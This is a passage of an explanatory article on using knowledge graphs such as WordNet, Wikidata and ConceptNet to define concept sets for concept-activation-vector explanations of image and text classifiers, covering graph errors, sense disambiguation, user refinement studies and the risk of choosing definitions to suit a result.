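# Using knowledge graphs to define concepts for explaining neural network classifiers

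## What concept-based explanations need, and what a knowledge graph supplies

A neural network classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into classes, for instance photographs by kind of animal or sentences by emotion. It stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, and people cannot work out why it classified a particular photograph as "zebra" just by reading them. A concept-based explanation takes an idea that people already have, such as "striped" or "fruit", and measures whether the network represents that idea internally and whether the idea affects the answer.

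Most concept-based explanation methods need a set of examples of each concept, and for most concepts nobody has assembled one. Knowledge graphs, which store facts about things and the relations between them, could help. Large free ones exist, such as Wikidata, which has over 100 million entries. A graph like this can be used to define what counts as "fruit", and its links lead to pictures and sentences about fruit. It is harder to establish whether explanations built this way deserve trust.

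### Why a map of important pixels is not enough

Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra" and we want to know whether the stripes influenced the label. A common tool is the saliency map, which shades each pixel according to how much a small change in that pixel would alter the score for "zebra". The map may highlight the animal's flank, but the flank is striped, black and white, hairy, and shaped like a horse's, so we can't tell from the map which of these concepts affected the score.

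Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) add two complaints in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to look through many maps and judge by eye. The user also cannot choose which concept a map picks up. If the ears are brighter in one cat picture than in another, it is hard to say how much ears matter to the class "cat". According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people want to ask instead whether a concept mattered and which of two concepts mattered more.

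Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and in some of the training sets many of the captions were wrong. They then ran each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy held up, it had been using the image. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the image and the caption had mattered to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The test covered only two kinds of saliency map, both from 2017, so the result may not apply to all later ones. However, even a perfect map would still have the problem with the zebra's flank.

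### Activations and concept detectors

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and turns it into a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Kim and colleagues proposed looking for the concept in that space rather than in the pixels.

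Researchers start with a concept set, which consists of photographs that show stripes (the positive examples) and random photographs (the negative examples). They run both groups through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. This classifier is the concept detector, which many papers call a probe. Training it does not change the network under study.

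A linear detector separates the groups with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Because the CAV represents "striped" as a direction inside the network, it can be used to test the original question. The test shifts the network's activation for each of many zebra photographs slightly along the CAV and checks whether the score for "zebra" goes up. The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of photographs for which the "zebra" score goes up.

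Kim and colleagues tested how much "striped" mattered to the zebra class compared with other patterns such as "dotted" and "zigzagged". As expected, "striped" was the most important in every case that passed their significance test. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute the vectors, repeats the zebra test and also finds that "striped" influences the class. An expected result is weak evidence that the method would catch an unexpected one, but the captioned pictures help because TCAV scores for them followed fairly closely what the networks had depended on.

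Part of the appeal is that the user needs to supply little. A concept need not be one of the network's classes ("striped" was not), and its examples need not come from the training data. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tried, which fits an earlier finding that a network's representation of a dumbbell included the arm holding it.

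### The shortage of labelled examples

The drawback is that the photographs are the procedure's only definition of "striped", so the detector can learn anything they have in common. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, presumably because of the executives' suits and ties. If so, an explanation in terms of "chief executive" would be partly about clothing.

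Good example sets for image concepts often come from Broden, which *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes as a merger of five existing datasets. It has 1,197 classes and, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), 63,305 images. Its coverage is very uneven. A colour has 59,250 samples on average, a texture 140 and a type of scene only 38. Zhou and colleagues used Broden to label single units of a network with concepts, and they point out that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. The other standard sets are narrower. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) lists Pascal VOC and MS COCO (everyday objects), ADE20k (scenes) and CUB (birds) alongside Broden, and observes that all of them together cover only a small part of what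 a user might ask about.

Existing labels can also be wrong. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a repackaged, 170-concept version of Broden distributed with the code of a well-known explanation method. Their first results were inconsistent, so they inspected the images for the concepts on which their image model had done worst. They found that 27 of the 170 concepts were mislabelled, including "clock", "mouth" and "faucet". They did not inspect the other concepts, so the true number may be higher.

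Making new labelled sets by hand is slow and expensive. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) calls the cost of annotation a significant burden for methods that need finely labelled images, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) attributes the poor scalability of networks trained on concept labels to the same cost. Researchers therefore tend to use existing labels. *Capsule Lens* (2026) takes 1,000 visual concepts from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people had already drawn and named boxes around objects, and 43 text concepts from a human-annotated source. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that the popular labelled text sets include reviews of beers and hotels, which are fine for controlled experiments but severely restrict the vocabulary of any explanation.

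Some methods do without labels by searching the activations for clusters or recurring directions and treating each one as a concept. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, note that the clusters may mean nothing to a person, and that somebody still has to inspect and name them. This moves the manual work to the end of the process. These methods are also awkward for the person with the zebra question, who already knew which concept she wanted to ask about.

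### What a knowledge graph holds

A knowledge graph consists of nodes and edges. A node stands for a thing or an idea, and an edge joins two nodes and carries a label for the relation between them. A small fragment looks like this:

```
apple (Q89)      -- is a kind of -->  fruit (Q3314483)
berry (Q13184)   -- is a kind of -->  fruit (Q3314483)
a photograph     -- depicts ------->  apple (Q89)
```

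The codes in brackets are Wikidata identifiers, which distinguish between different meanings of the same word. The company Apple has its own identifier, Q312, so a search by identifier will not confuse it with the fruit. The "is a kind of" edges show what the concept includes. Apple and berry are sub-concepts of fruit, and a user who doesn't consider berries fruit can leave them out. The "depicts" edge connects the concept to an example, in this case a picture in Wikimedia Commons, the free media archive linked to Wikidata. For text, the examples are Wikipedia articles.

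This is close to what many researchers already mean by a concept. By default, Lee and colleagues define a concept as something that natural language can describe, such as a set of synonyms in WordNet, a graph of English words that linguists maintain. They complain that concepts in explanation research are "only vaguely interrelated" and argue that the field should borrow from knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with recording facts and relations in a form a computer can reason with.

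A knowledge graph can define a concept well and still lead to few examples of it. Tětková and colleagues report 1,818 images and 2,266 sentences for fruit, and 1,431 images and 313 sentences for apple. Berry has only 192 images and 119 sentences, fewer than the 200 positive examples they usually use to train a detector.

### The study by Tětková and colleagues

The fullest test of the idea comes from this group, at the Technical University of Denmark. It covers three questions, which the group calls existence, uniqueness and relevance. Existence is whether knowledge graphs can produce usable concept sets. Uniqueness is whether the results stay the same when the type of detector, the source of the data or the particular sample changes. Relevance is whether models arrange concepts internally the way the graph does, with apple near fruit and far from minivan.

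They tested four models on the questions, each in two versions. The pretrained version has been trained generally on a large body of data, and the fine-tuned version has then been trained further on a specific task.

| Model | Input | Task of the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| data2vec | images | classifying ImageNet photographs |
| ViT (Vision Transformer) | images | classifying ImageNet photographs |
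| RoBERTa | text | recognising emotions (the Go Emotions dataset) |
| BERT | text | recognising emotions (the "emotion" dataset) |

The main concepts are sport, fruit and motor vehicle, each with a few dozen sub-concepts. The group adds five everyday concepts from Pascal VOC, such as bicycle and cat, for comparison with hand-labelled pictures. Its answers to the three questions are broadly favourable, but it warns that two example sets for the same concept can still produce noticeably different vectors.

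Two features of the design limit what those answers can establish. First, the study examines the detectors and their stability but does not measure how much a concept influences a class. For the text models, it is hard to see what such a measurement would have shown, since motor vehicles have no obvious relevance to classifying emotions. Second, every concept is a kind of thing or activity, which a hierarchy of "is a kind of" edges handles well. The study does not test whether a graph would work equally well for a property, such as "striped" in the zebra question.

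### Other uses of graphs in explanation

Tětková and colleagues start with the graph and derive the concepts, the examples and the detector from it. Other papers in this literature use graphs differently, but their similar titles make the approaches easy to confuse. One other approach uses the graph as a vocabulary for naming neurons. The researcher starts with a single unit of the network and looks for the graph entry that best covers the inputs the unit responds to.

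Other researchers take their concepts from elsewhere and use a graph to display their findings. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called BAGEL, which compares how often a concept accompanies a class in the data with how strongly the network's layers associate the two. It draws green edges for associations present in both the data and the network, blue for those in the data alone and red for those in the network alone. In a network trained to tell huskies from wolves, the edges to "forest", "mountain" and "wood" were red, which suggests that the network relied on backgrounds.

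*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) erases one concept at a time from a photograph, records how far the classifier's confidence falls, and stores the results in a graph that links images, concepts and classes. Language models and human raters rated reports based on this graph 4.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.31 for reports based on the same results as plain text, though the comparison covered only five classes.

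### The procedure in outline

With a knowledge graph as the source of the concept, an explanation takes the following steps:

1. Choose a graph and find the entry for the concept.
2. Compare the entry with the intended meaning, move to a broader or narrower one if necessary, and decide which sub-concepts to include.
3. Collect images or sentences through the entry's links as positive examples, and random ones as negative examples.
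4. Run both groups through the network, record the activations at a layer, and train a concept detector on them.
5. Score how much the concept influences the class in question.
6. Check that the result survives a change of examples, and that the detector has found the intended concept and not something that merely occurs with it.

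## Choosing a graph and the right entry in it

To test a concept, a user first needs a graph that contains it. Tětková and colleagues set up their procedure for three free general-purpose graphs: WordNet, Wikidata and ConceptNet. The graphs differ in what a node stands for, which affects how hard it is to find the right entry and get from it to examples.

### Three general-purpose graphs

A node in WordNet is a synset, a set of English words that share one meaning. "Car" and "automobile" belong to the same synset, while "bat" the animal and "bat" the club belong to different ones. The most important relation here is "kind of". Linguists and lexicographers wrote the more than 100,000 entries by a documented method. WordNet has no pictures, but ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train many image classifiers, uses synsets as its categories.

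Princeton University, where WordNet began, has stopped developing it. A volunteer project, Open English WordNet, continues the work and has published a new edition about once a year since 2019. NLTK, the Python toolkit that Tětková and colleagues use to read WordNet, still loads an old Princeton release by default, so concepts that entered English recently may be missing.

Wikidata is much larger, with over 120 million entries by 2025, according to Zhao and Takeda (2025) in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*. Each entry, called an item, has a Q-number, and each relation has a P-number. Two relations form the hierarchy. "Instance of" (P31) links an individual to its class, such as Douglas Adams to human. "Subclass of" (P279) links a class to a broader class, such as human to person.

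Most Wikidata items are individuals rather than concepts, and it is hard to say how many are concepts. Tětková and colleagues give 23,000 classes. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) counts 115,360 items that have an instance, about 4.2 million that have a subclass or a superclass, and 17.7 million that are instances of the item "class". The last figure includes 6.1 million lists, which few people would call concepts. Users are therefore unlikely to find a tidy list of concepts to browse.

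People can search Wikidata by name, or write a query in SPARQL, a query language, to find everything that has a certain relation to an item. Patel-Schneider and Doğan compared three public services for such queries in 2024. The official one was usually less than a minute behind the live data but often timed out on complicated queries. QLever, at the University of Freiburg, was usually by far the fastest, but its operators updated its data only once a week.

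ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, which began collecting everyday facts from volunteers in 1999. Its nodes are words and phrases, and its edges represent relations such as HasA, MadeOf, HasProperty and UsedFor. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, report 36 core relations, over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English. Tětková and colleagues give a much lower count of over 200,000 concepts. About 18 million of the edges come from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Everyday facts, such as a wheel being part of a car, come mostly from volunteers and online games that collect common knowledge.

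The raw entries need cleaning, so Tětková and colleagues remove duplicates, strip articles such as "the", and discard any entry longer than three words. Upkeep is also a concern. Speer (2020), in *ConceptNet 5.8*, announced a release meant mainly to make the graph easier to maintain. According to KMWorld's *ConceptNet continues to improve natural language understanding in latest update*, the release also made it easier for others to run a copy of the API, the service through which programs query the graph. A project that depends on ConceptNet in 2026 would do well to keep such a copy, since the data is several years old and the public server is not guaranteed to stay up.

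| | WordNet | Wikidata | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A node is | a set of words with one meaning | an item with a Q-number | a word or phrase |
| Size | over 100,000 synsets | over 120 million items | over 8 million nodes in many languages |
| Useful relations | kind of | instance of, subclass of, part of, has use | IsA, HasA, MadeOf, HasProperty, PartOf |
| Who writes it | linguists and lexicographers | anyone, with help from bots | volunteers, plus imports from Wiktionary, WordNet and others |
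| Route to examples | photographs in ImageNet | Wikimedia Commons and Wikipedia | none directly |

Tětková and colleagues recommend ConceptNet for finding common-sense properties of a known class, and WordNet for exploring broader and narrower concepts. For example, someone with a zebra classifier but no concept in mind could start by looking up what ConceptNet lists under HasProperty for "zebra", while someone who wants varieties of fruit would do better with WordNet. In its own experiments, the group took the concept hierarchy from WordNet and used Wikidata to specify each concept's meaning and find examples. This division seems sensible because WordNet's hierarchy is cleaner and only Wikidata links directly to a large media archive.

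### When to use a specialist graph

For medical uses, Tětková and colleagues point to BioKG and PharmaKG, two graphs about drugs, genes and diseases. Such a graph is better than a general one when the classifier depends on distinctions that only specialists make, or when the general graph is unreliable in that field.

Biology and medicine are among the fields where Wikidata is weakest. "Gene" and "protein" are near the top of Patel-Schneider and Doğan's list of classes with contradictory links. "Disease" is also difficult because, according to *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024), it covers both kinds of disease and individual patients' cases. A doctor who asks whether a model relies on signs of a disease needs to know which of these the examples show.

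A specialist graph may define a concept precisely but contain no pictures of it, so the user would need to get examples from a hospital archive or a labelled medical dataset. The graph also has to match the classifier's input. BioKG and PharmaKG look better suited to classifying biomedical text than X-rays, because the relation between a drug and a protein doesn't appear on a scan.

### Picking the right meaning

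Suppose a user types "house". The tool that Tětková and colleagues built searches Wikidata and offers these items, each with a short description:

- house, a building usually intended for living in
- House, an American television medical drama
- house music, a kind of electronic dance music from Chicago
- United States House of Representatives, the lower house of Congress

The user picks the building, and from then on the tool uses that item's number instead of the word. It then shows examples so that the user can check whether they match what she had in mind. If they don't, she can move to a broader or narrower entry.

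She can also add sub-concepts, such as cottage or tree house, to make the examples more varied. Each sub-concept also needs to be matched to the right entry, even when the main concept already is. If "apple" were matched to the company (Q312) instead of the fruit (Q89), the concept set for fruit would include phones and shop fronts. Similarly, "date" could be matched to a calendar day. The tool lists the possible items for each name and lets the user reject them all.

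Descriptions also help users notice subtler differences. The group's paper calls its item for fruit, Q3314483, both "fruit" and "edible fruit". An acorn is a fruit to a botanist, but it doesn't belong in a set of edible fruits. A user who reads only the label could easily choose an entry that includes more or less than she intends, and the detector would then measure a slightly different concept from the one she asked about.

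Automatic matching by name has no such safeguard. *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Mercury", which can mean the planet or the metal. The paper warns that systems which turn a photograph into a name, and then search Wikidata for that name, discard the information in the photograph that would have shown which meaning was correct.

ConceptNet makes this step harder because most of its nodes are plain words. Speer and colleagues give the example of "lead", which is one node despite its several meanings. Version 5.5 can separate a noun from a verb but makes no finer distinctions, so it can't separate the four meanings of "house" listed above, which are all nouns. The group chose this design deliberately because ordinary text is also ambiguous, and ambiguous nodes are easy to match to it. The ambiguity is a disadvantage for building a concept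 set, because a user who finds a concept in ConceptNet still has to identify it in Wikidata before collecting pictures.

### Connecting WordNet to Wikidata

A user who takes the concepts from WordNet and the examples from Wikidata has to find the Wikidata item for every synset. Tětková and colleagues do this by hand. They extract the synsets up to two levels below the main concept, search Wikidata for each name, and choose the item whose description fits best.

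This is accurate if the person is careful, but it takes time. The image experiments used 109 sub-concepts of three main concepts (sport, fruit and motor vehicle), after those with too few pictures were dropped, so somebody had to make more than a hundred such choices.

Many Wikidata items already have the number of the matching synset stored on them, and a program can look it up. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonVQA*, use this to connect labelled objects in photographs to facts about them. For a traffic light the steps are:

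```
label on the photograph:   traffic_light.n.01
number from NLTK:          06887235-n
SPARQL query:              which item has this synset number?
result:                    the Wikidata item "traffic light"
```

This method requires no judgement, so the same input gives the same item unless someone edits the stored number. It fails where Wikidata has no number for a synset. It can also fail because synset numbers change between releases of WordNet. ImageNet uses an older release and lists the same sense of "traffic light" as n06874185. A program that looks up an ImageNet number in a field meant for the newer release will find nothing, or possibly the wrong item.

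Tran and colleagues do not measure how often the links are right, but they asked 20 people to check 1,000 of the questions they had generated from the linked facts, and 96% of the answers were correct. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample also included questions about landmarks, which they had linked by name rather than by synset number.

A language model can settle cases that a simple lookup cannot. *CodeGraph* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) looks for Wikidata items to match tens of thousands of labels, such as "neuroscience" or "dynamic programming". A language model had written these labels to describe files of computer code. *CodeGraph* searches Wikidata's names and aliases for each label and filters the results by class. If exactly one candidate remains, it accepts that candidate. If there are several or none, a second language model reads the candidates' descriptions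 and either picks one or rejects them all. *CodeGraph* then follows "subclass of" links two steps up from the chosen item to find broader concepts.

With this procedure the group linked between 89% (algorithms) and 98.6% (application domains) of its labels. Those percentages measure only how many labels received an item, and the group does not report what share of the links is correct. A model that never rejected a candidate would also score highly. The group did not map synsets, which should be easier because each has a written definition that the model could compare with Wikidata's descriptions. For a concept set of ordinary size, it would be reasonable to use stored numbers where they exist, let a model propose items for the rest, and have a person read through the result.

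### Errors in Wikidata's hierarchy

Anyone can edit Wikidata, and the site does not prompt editors to confirm a change that contradicts the rest of the hierarchy. Many editors confuse "instance of" with "subclass of". Patel-Schneider and Doğan cite earlier counts of classes that were both an instance and a subclass of the same other class. There were 15,177 in early 2016 and 2,035,434 about five years later, concentrated in biology. Wikidata also grew over those years, but by a much smaller factor.

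Zhao and Takeda drew random entries from six fields, 100 at a time, and checked the links above each one against a strict pattern. In most fields at least 40% of the entries failed, and in genetics and geography between 80% and nearly 100% did. They also found that only 43,065 of 4.92 million classes had exactly one "subclass of" link, no "instance of" link and at least one instance. But these rules count any extra link as an error, even a harmless one, and Zhao and Takeda caution against concluding that the rest of Wikidata is unreliable.

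Whether such errors damage a concept set depends on how the program collects examples. For "fruit", it looks for pictures of the item itself, of its subclasses at any depth, and of instances of any of these. If apple is both an instance and a subclass of fruit, the program finds it either way and no harm results. But suppose an editor has recorded apple only as an instance of fruit:

```
Granny Smith -- subclass of --> apple -- subclass of --> fruit    found
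Granny Smith -- subclass of --> apple -- instance of --> fruit    missed
```

In the second line, the program still finds apple but misses the varieties below it, because it does not look for subclasses of an instance. The resulting concept set is less diverse, and the output does not show that anything is missing.

Wrong links can also bring in irrelevant material. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* reports that "foil" is placed under "concrete object" because a foil is an ornament and under "abstract entity" because it is a motif, so a collection of pictures of abstract entities would include ornaments. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found that "Bennifer", the press's name for a celebrity couple, was recorded as an instance of Jennifer Lopez. They found 591 items recorded as instances of individual humans, 538 of them because of a single misplaced link.

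That last finding suggests that a few corrections can help a lot, and some did. The pair removed 113 loops in which an item was, directly or indirectly, an instance of itself, along with some related errors. Afterwards, the number of classes with an implausibly long chain of instances below them, six levels or more, fell from 1,413 to 722. In their other main repair, they tried to separate classes that sat at two incompatible levels of the hierarchy, but the number of these rose from 3,159 to 3,446, which they call disappointing. Other people were also editing Wikidata during this time, so neither change is due only to the repairs.

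The risk is probably modest for a concept like "motor vehicle", because the classes with the most contradictions are either very general, such as "entity" and "product", or biological. A user can also read through a few dozen subclasses in a few minutes. This is worth doing even if the list of concepts came from WordNet. Tětková and colleagues take the tree from WordNet, but their image search follows Wikidata's links below each item, so any errors in those links enter the concept set.

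Coverage is also uneven. Among the classes that passed Zhao and Takeda's strict test, a few large groups, including biological taxa, astronomical radio sources, music albums and United States patents, hold most of the instances. Thousands of other groups have fewer than ten instances each. The large groups reflect what people have imported in bulk, which has little to do with what a user might want to ask a classifier about.

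### Person categories in WordNet

WordNet has fewer structural errors, but it includes insults because its lexicographers set out to record the words of English. ImageNet used WordNet's synsets as labels for photographs and ended up with 2,832 categories of people. Some of these categories had slurs for names, and others, such as "philanthropist", named traits that no photograph can show.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), some of them from the ImageNet team, reviewed these categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They judged 1,593 unsafe because the word was offensive in any context or could be when applied to a stranger in a photograph. People then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239, and only 158 reached the threshold. The ImageNet team later removed most of the person categories from the full dataset.

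Categories removed from ImageNet still exist as synsets in WordNet. A program that adds every sub-concept of "person" will collect slurs along with occupations, so someone has to review the list first. ConceptNet had a similar problem with hateful terms imported from Wiktionary, and KMWorld reports that the developers filtered some of them out in version 5.8.

The ratings also matter for inoffensive concepts. If people cannot say what a concept looks like, its detector may learn something else, as the one for "chief executive" apparently learned suits and ties. Before using an entry for an image model, the user should check whether a stranger could recognise the concept from a picture alone.

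### Asking a language model instead

A user could skip the graph and ask a language model to list the kinds of fruit, or the features that distinguish a zebra. Some earlier explanation methods got their concepts from GPT-3 this way. Tětková and colleagues object that such models are not always reliable, can give different answers to the same question, and have been found to lack common sense and an understanding of cause and effect. They prefer graphs "curated by experts", but say that combining a language model with a graph might be useful later.

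Part of this case has aged. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its lapses of common sense are poor evidence about what a current model would put on a list of fruits. The complaint about reproducibility was fair for GPT-3, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so that nobody can now rerun a list made with it. It applies less to a model whose weights are public. Pennino and colleagues chose such a model for their labels so that other groups could inspect and reuse exactly the same one. (They did run it with some randomness, so an identical rerun would also need fixed settings.)

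The graphs are also less stable and involve less expert curation than the argument suggests. Experts curated WordNet, but not Wikidata, which anyone can edit, or most of ConceptNet. A Wikidata query can give a different result next month, and Patel-Schneider and Doğan note that Wikidata's operators keep each full copy of the data online for only a few months. Whichever source a researcher uses, she can repeat the explanation only if she saves the list of concepts and the examples.

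*CodeGraph* offers some recent evidence on reliability, although its labels describe computer code rather than list concepts for a classifier. Students with advanced training judged a sample of the labels that its language model had written. They accepted 68.4%, rejected 17.7% and were unsure about the rest. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so some of the rejections may reflect unclear categories more than bad labels. A second language model checked a larger sample and accepted about 88%. Pennino and colleagues treat 68.4% and 88% as the lower and upper limits of the true precision. Even at the upper limit, roughly one label in eight would be wrong, which is too many to use the labels without checking them.

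Linking a model's list to a graph helps identify names that refer to the same concept. In the same study, the model's 36,879 linked names for application domains corresponded to 12,144 different Wikidata items, about three names per item. Without the graph, a user might have trained three detectors for one concept and taken their agreement as confirmation.

The two sources are therefore less different in practice than they seem. A language model can quickly suggest concepts that the user hadn't thought of, including properties like "striped" that a hierarchy of kinds handles poorly. But it supplies only names. To get example pictures from Wikimedia Commons, the user still has to find the right Wikidata item for each name, and "apple" is just as ambiguous when a language model suggests it.

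## Fitting the concept to what the user means

Two users can intend the same sense of a word but want different concepts. Suppose both ask whether "sport" influences a network that recognises photographs of stadiums. One means team games such as football, while the other means any physical contest, including gymnastics and cycling. Pictures of team games tend to share grass pitches and crowds, so a detector trained on them might show that "sport" has a strong influence on "stadium". Pictures of the wider range of contests have less scenery in common, so a detector trained on them might show a weak influence. Neither user would be wrong, because they asked about different concepts.

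A broad entry can still produce a narrow set of examples. Tětková and colleagues collected 22,558 pictures for sport, but only 450 for cycling and 183 for gymnastics. A random sample of 200 sport pictures would include about four of cycling and one or two of gymnastics. The researchers also found that their models' representations of different sports were more spread out than those of different fruits, and they warn that an explanation can depend on how broadly the user defines the concept.

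### The refinement procedure

Once the user has picked the right meaning of a word, the group's tool lets her adjust the concept by looking at samples instead of writing a definition. If the sample for "house" is too narrow, she moves up to "building", and if it is too broad, she moves down to an entry such as "detached house". When a sample matches what she had in mind, she accepts or rejects each sub-concept of that entry, and a program then collects the full concept set.

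Suppose Ruth and Karl both want to know whether "house" affects a network's score for "picket fence". Ruth suspects that the network relies on family homes in the background, while Karl thinks that any building would do. They might make these choices:

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning chosen | a building usually intended for living in | a building usually intended for living in |
| Reaction to the sample | about right | too narrow |
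| Final entry | house | building |
| Sub-concepts accepted | detached house, cottage | house, barn, church |
| Sub-concepts rejected | tree house | none |

Ruth's examples are all homes, many of them with gardens, while Karl's include church towers and farmyards. If the network relies on family homes, Ruth's detector will probably show a strong influence and Karl's a weaker one. If both report their results under the word they typed, readers will see two contradictory claims about "house".

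Rejecting a sub-concept may have less effect than Ruth expects. The group's image search includes everything below an item in Wikidata, so it would return the tree houses again unless the program explicitly excluded them. Even if it did, her negative examples are random photographs, and hardly any of them will show a tree house. Training therefore provides little evidence that tree houses don't count, and the detector may well respond to them. If the distinction matters to her, she should add some tree houses to the negative examples.

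Tětková and colleagues present the procedure as a way to personalise explanations, but they report no test with users. Their claim that the concepts reflect a user's intentions is based on the design of the workflow. Evidence about how people handle this kind of task has to come from other systems.

### How much users differ

The largest of these studies, *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022), examines film attributes such as "funny" and "violent", which have no agreed definition. The researchers' recommender system represents each film as a list of numbers learned from users' ratings, and they trained CAVs on those lists much as one would for "striped".

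They distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In subjectivity of degree, two people would rank films the same way from least to most violent but draw the line for "violent" at different points. In subjectivity of sense, they would rank the films differently, for example because one uses "funny" to mean slapstick and the other uses it to mean dry political satire. A single CAV with a different threshold for each user can handle disagreement about degree, but disagreement about sense requires separate CAVs. To find the senses, their program divides users into groups, trains a CAV for each group, moves each user to the group whose CAV best fits that user's use of the word, and repeats the training and regrouping.

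The group tested this on data from 100 raters, who had used 60 attributes to compare films they had seen. It trained the CAVs on 80 raters at a time and tested them on the other 20. With one CAV per attribute, the rank correlation between the CAVs' ordering of films and the raters' was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With several CAVs per attribute, about four on average, it rose to 0.67.

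Some of that gain may be spurious, because extra definitions improve the fit even when there is nothing to find. In another test, the group included a meaningless attribute, whether a film came out in an odd or an even year. One CAV ordered 51% of film pairs correctly, about what guessing would give, and allowing several senses raised this to 59%. The group also made an artificial "funny" attribute by merging the labels "parody", "satire" and "dark humor". For this attribute, allowing several senses raised accuracy from 71% to 87%. This gain is much larger, so the method seems to detect real differences in meaning. The group also tested whether its CAVs improve recommendations when a user asks for something "less violent", but only with simulated users.

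*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of similar disagreement over "healthy food". A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, sorted 200 photographs using only a short description of the concept. Nine people each worked on a definition with one of two methods, then labelled the photographs according to their own idea of healthy food. On average, people who used one method accepted 33% of the pictures the model had called healthy, and people who used the other accepted 73%. The groups were tiny, and the methods themselves may have changed people's standards, since one showed many more doubtful cases than the other. Even so, the model's answer can't be assumed to match what everyone means by the phrase.

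### Whether people can refine a concept

Wang and colleagues' system, Agile Deliberation, resembles the graph procedure, except that a language model proposes the sub-concepts. For "healthy food", it proposes categories such as healthy drinks and raw ingredients, with sample pictures, and the user marks each category as inside or outside the concept or discards it. The system then searches for borderline pictures, such as salads with creamy sauces, for the user to label and comment on. A language model revises the definition to fit the user's answers. A vision-language model then classifies new pictures, using the finished definition as its instructions.

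The nine participants, none of them professional content moderators, each did two sessions of about 90 minutes. They used the system in one session and refined a different concept by hand in the other, with an image search engine and an automatically written draft. The second concept, "paid to play", covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. F1, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the resulting classifier matched each person's own labels. It combines the share of the classifier's positives that the person also labeled positive with the share of the person's positives that the classifier found.

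| Concept and method | F1 from the short description | F1 after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Paid to play, with the system | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Refinement helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the short description already worked well and left little room for improvement. Even with the system, the classifiers disagreed with their users about many pictures. Participants reported less effort and stress with the system than when working by hand, but did not rate themselves significantly more successful at expressing their idea. There were few participants, so the comparison between the two methods is weak evidence.

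The interviews also support the design of the graph tool, which suggests broader and narrower entries so users do not have to think of them. People working by hand tried about seven searches each and often kept to one kind of doubtful case. One participant said it was hard to think of searches that would contradict the definition.

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of adjustment with more people. Its method, YoursProtoP, applies to networks that classify a picture by matching patches of it to learned visual parts called prototypes. A prototype sometimes mixes two features, such as a bird's head and its wing. When this happens, the user sorts the matching patches into two groups, and the program trains a separate prototype for each.

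The study had 54 online participants, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each looked at ten prototypes that the program had picked as the most mixed. Participants agreed that 92% of these were inconsistent for birds, 86% for cars and 71% for pets. After splitting the prototypes themselves, they rated 88%, 84% and 80% of the results as more consistent. The sorting took six to ten minutes on average for around 100 decisions, which is manageable. However, participants were rating their own splits, and nobody rated a random split for comparison.

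Participants sorted the patches in much the same way for birds (89% agreement) and cars (87%), so personal definitions would have added little. For pets, agreement was only 50%. Michalski and colleagues suggest that some of the pet prototypes contained more than two features, which a two-way split cannot separate.

YoursProtoP changes the network to have separate parts for the user's two groups, whereas refining a graph concept changes only the measurement. The network may not use the refined concept at all.

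### Choosing a definition to suit the result

A user who can freely redefine a concept can keep redefining it until she gets the explanation she expected. Suppose Ruth's first test shows no influence of "house" on "picket fence". She could remove the cottages and test again, then try the broader concept "building", and report whichever version showed an influence. She could do this without meaning to mislead anyone, since each change can look like a sensible correction.

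P-hacking means trying many statistical analyses and reporting only the significant ones. *X Hacking* (2024) describes a similar problem in explanations of machine-learning models. It points out that any choice a researcher makes in response to the data is vulnerable to this problem, whether or not she means to mislead. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one such explanation while withholding others that would be preferable under an agreed criterion.

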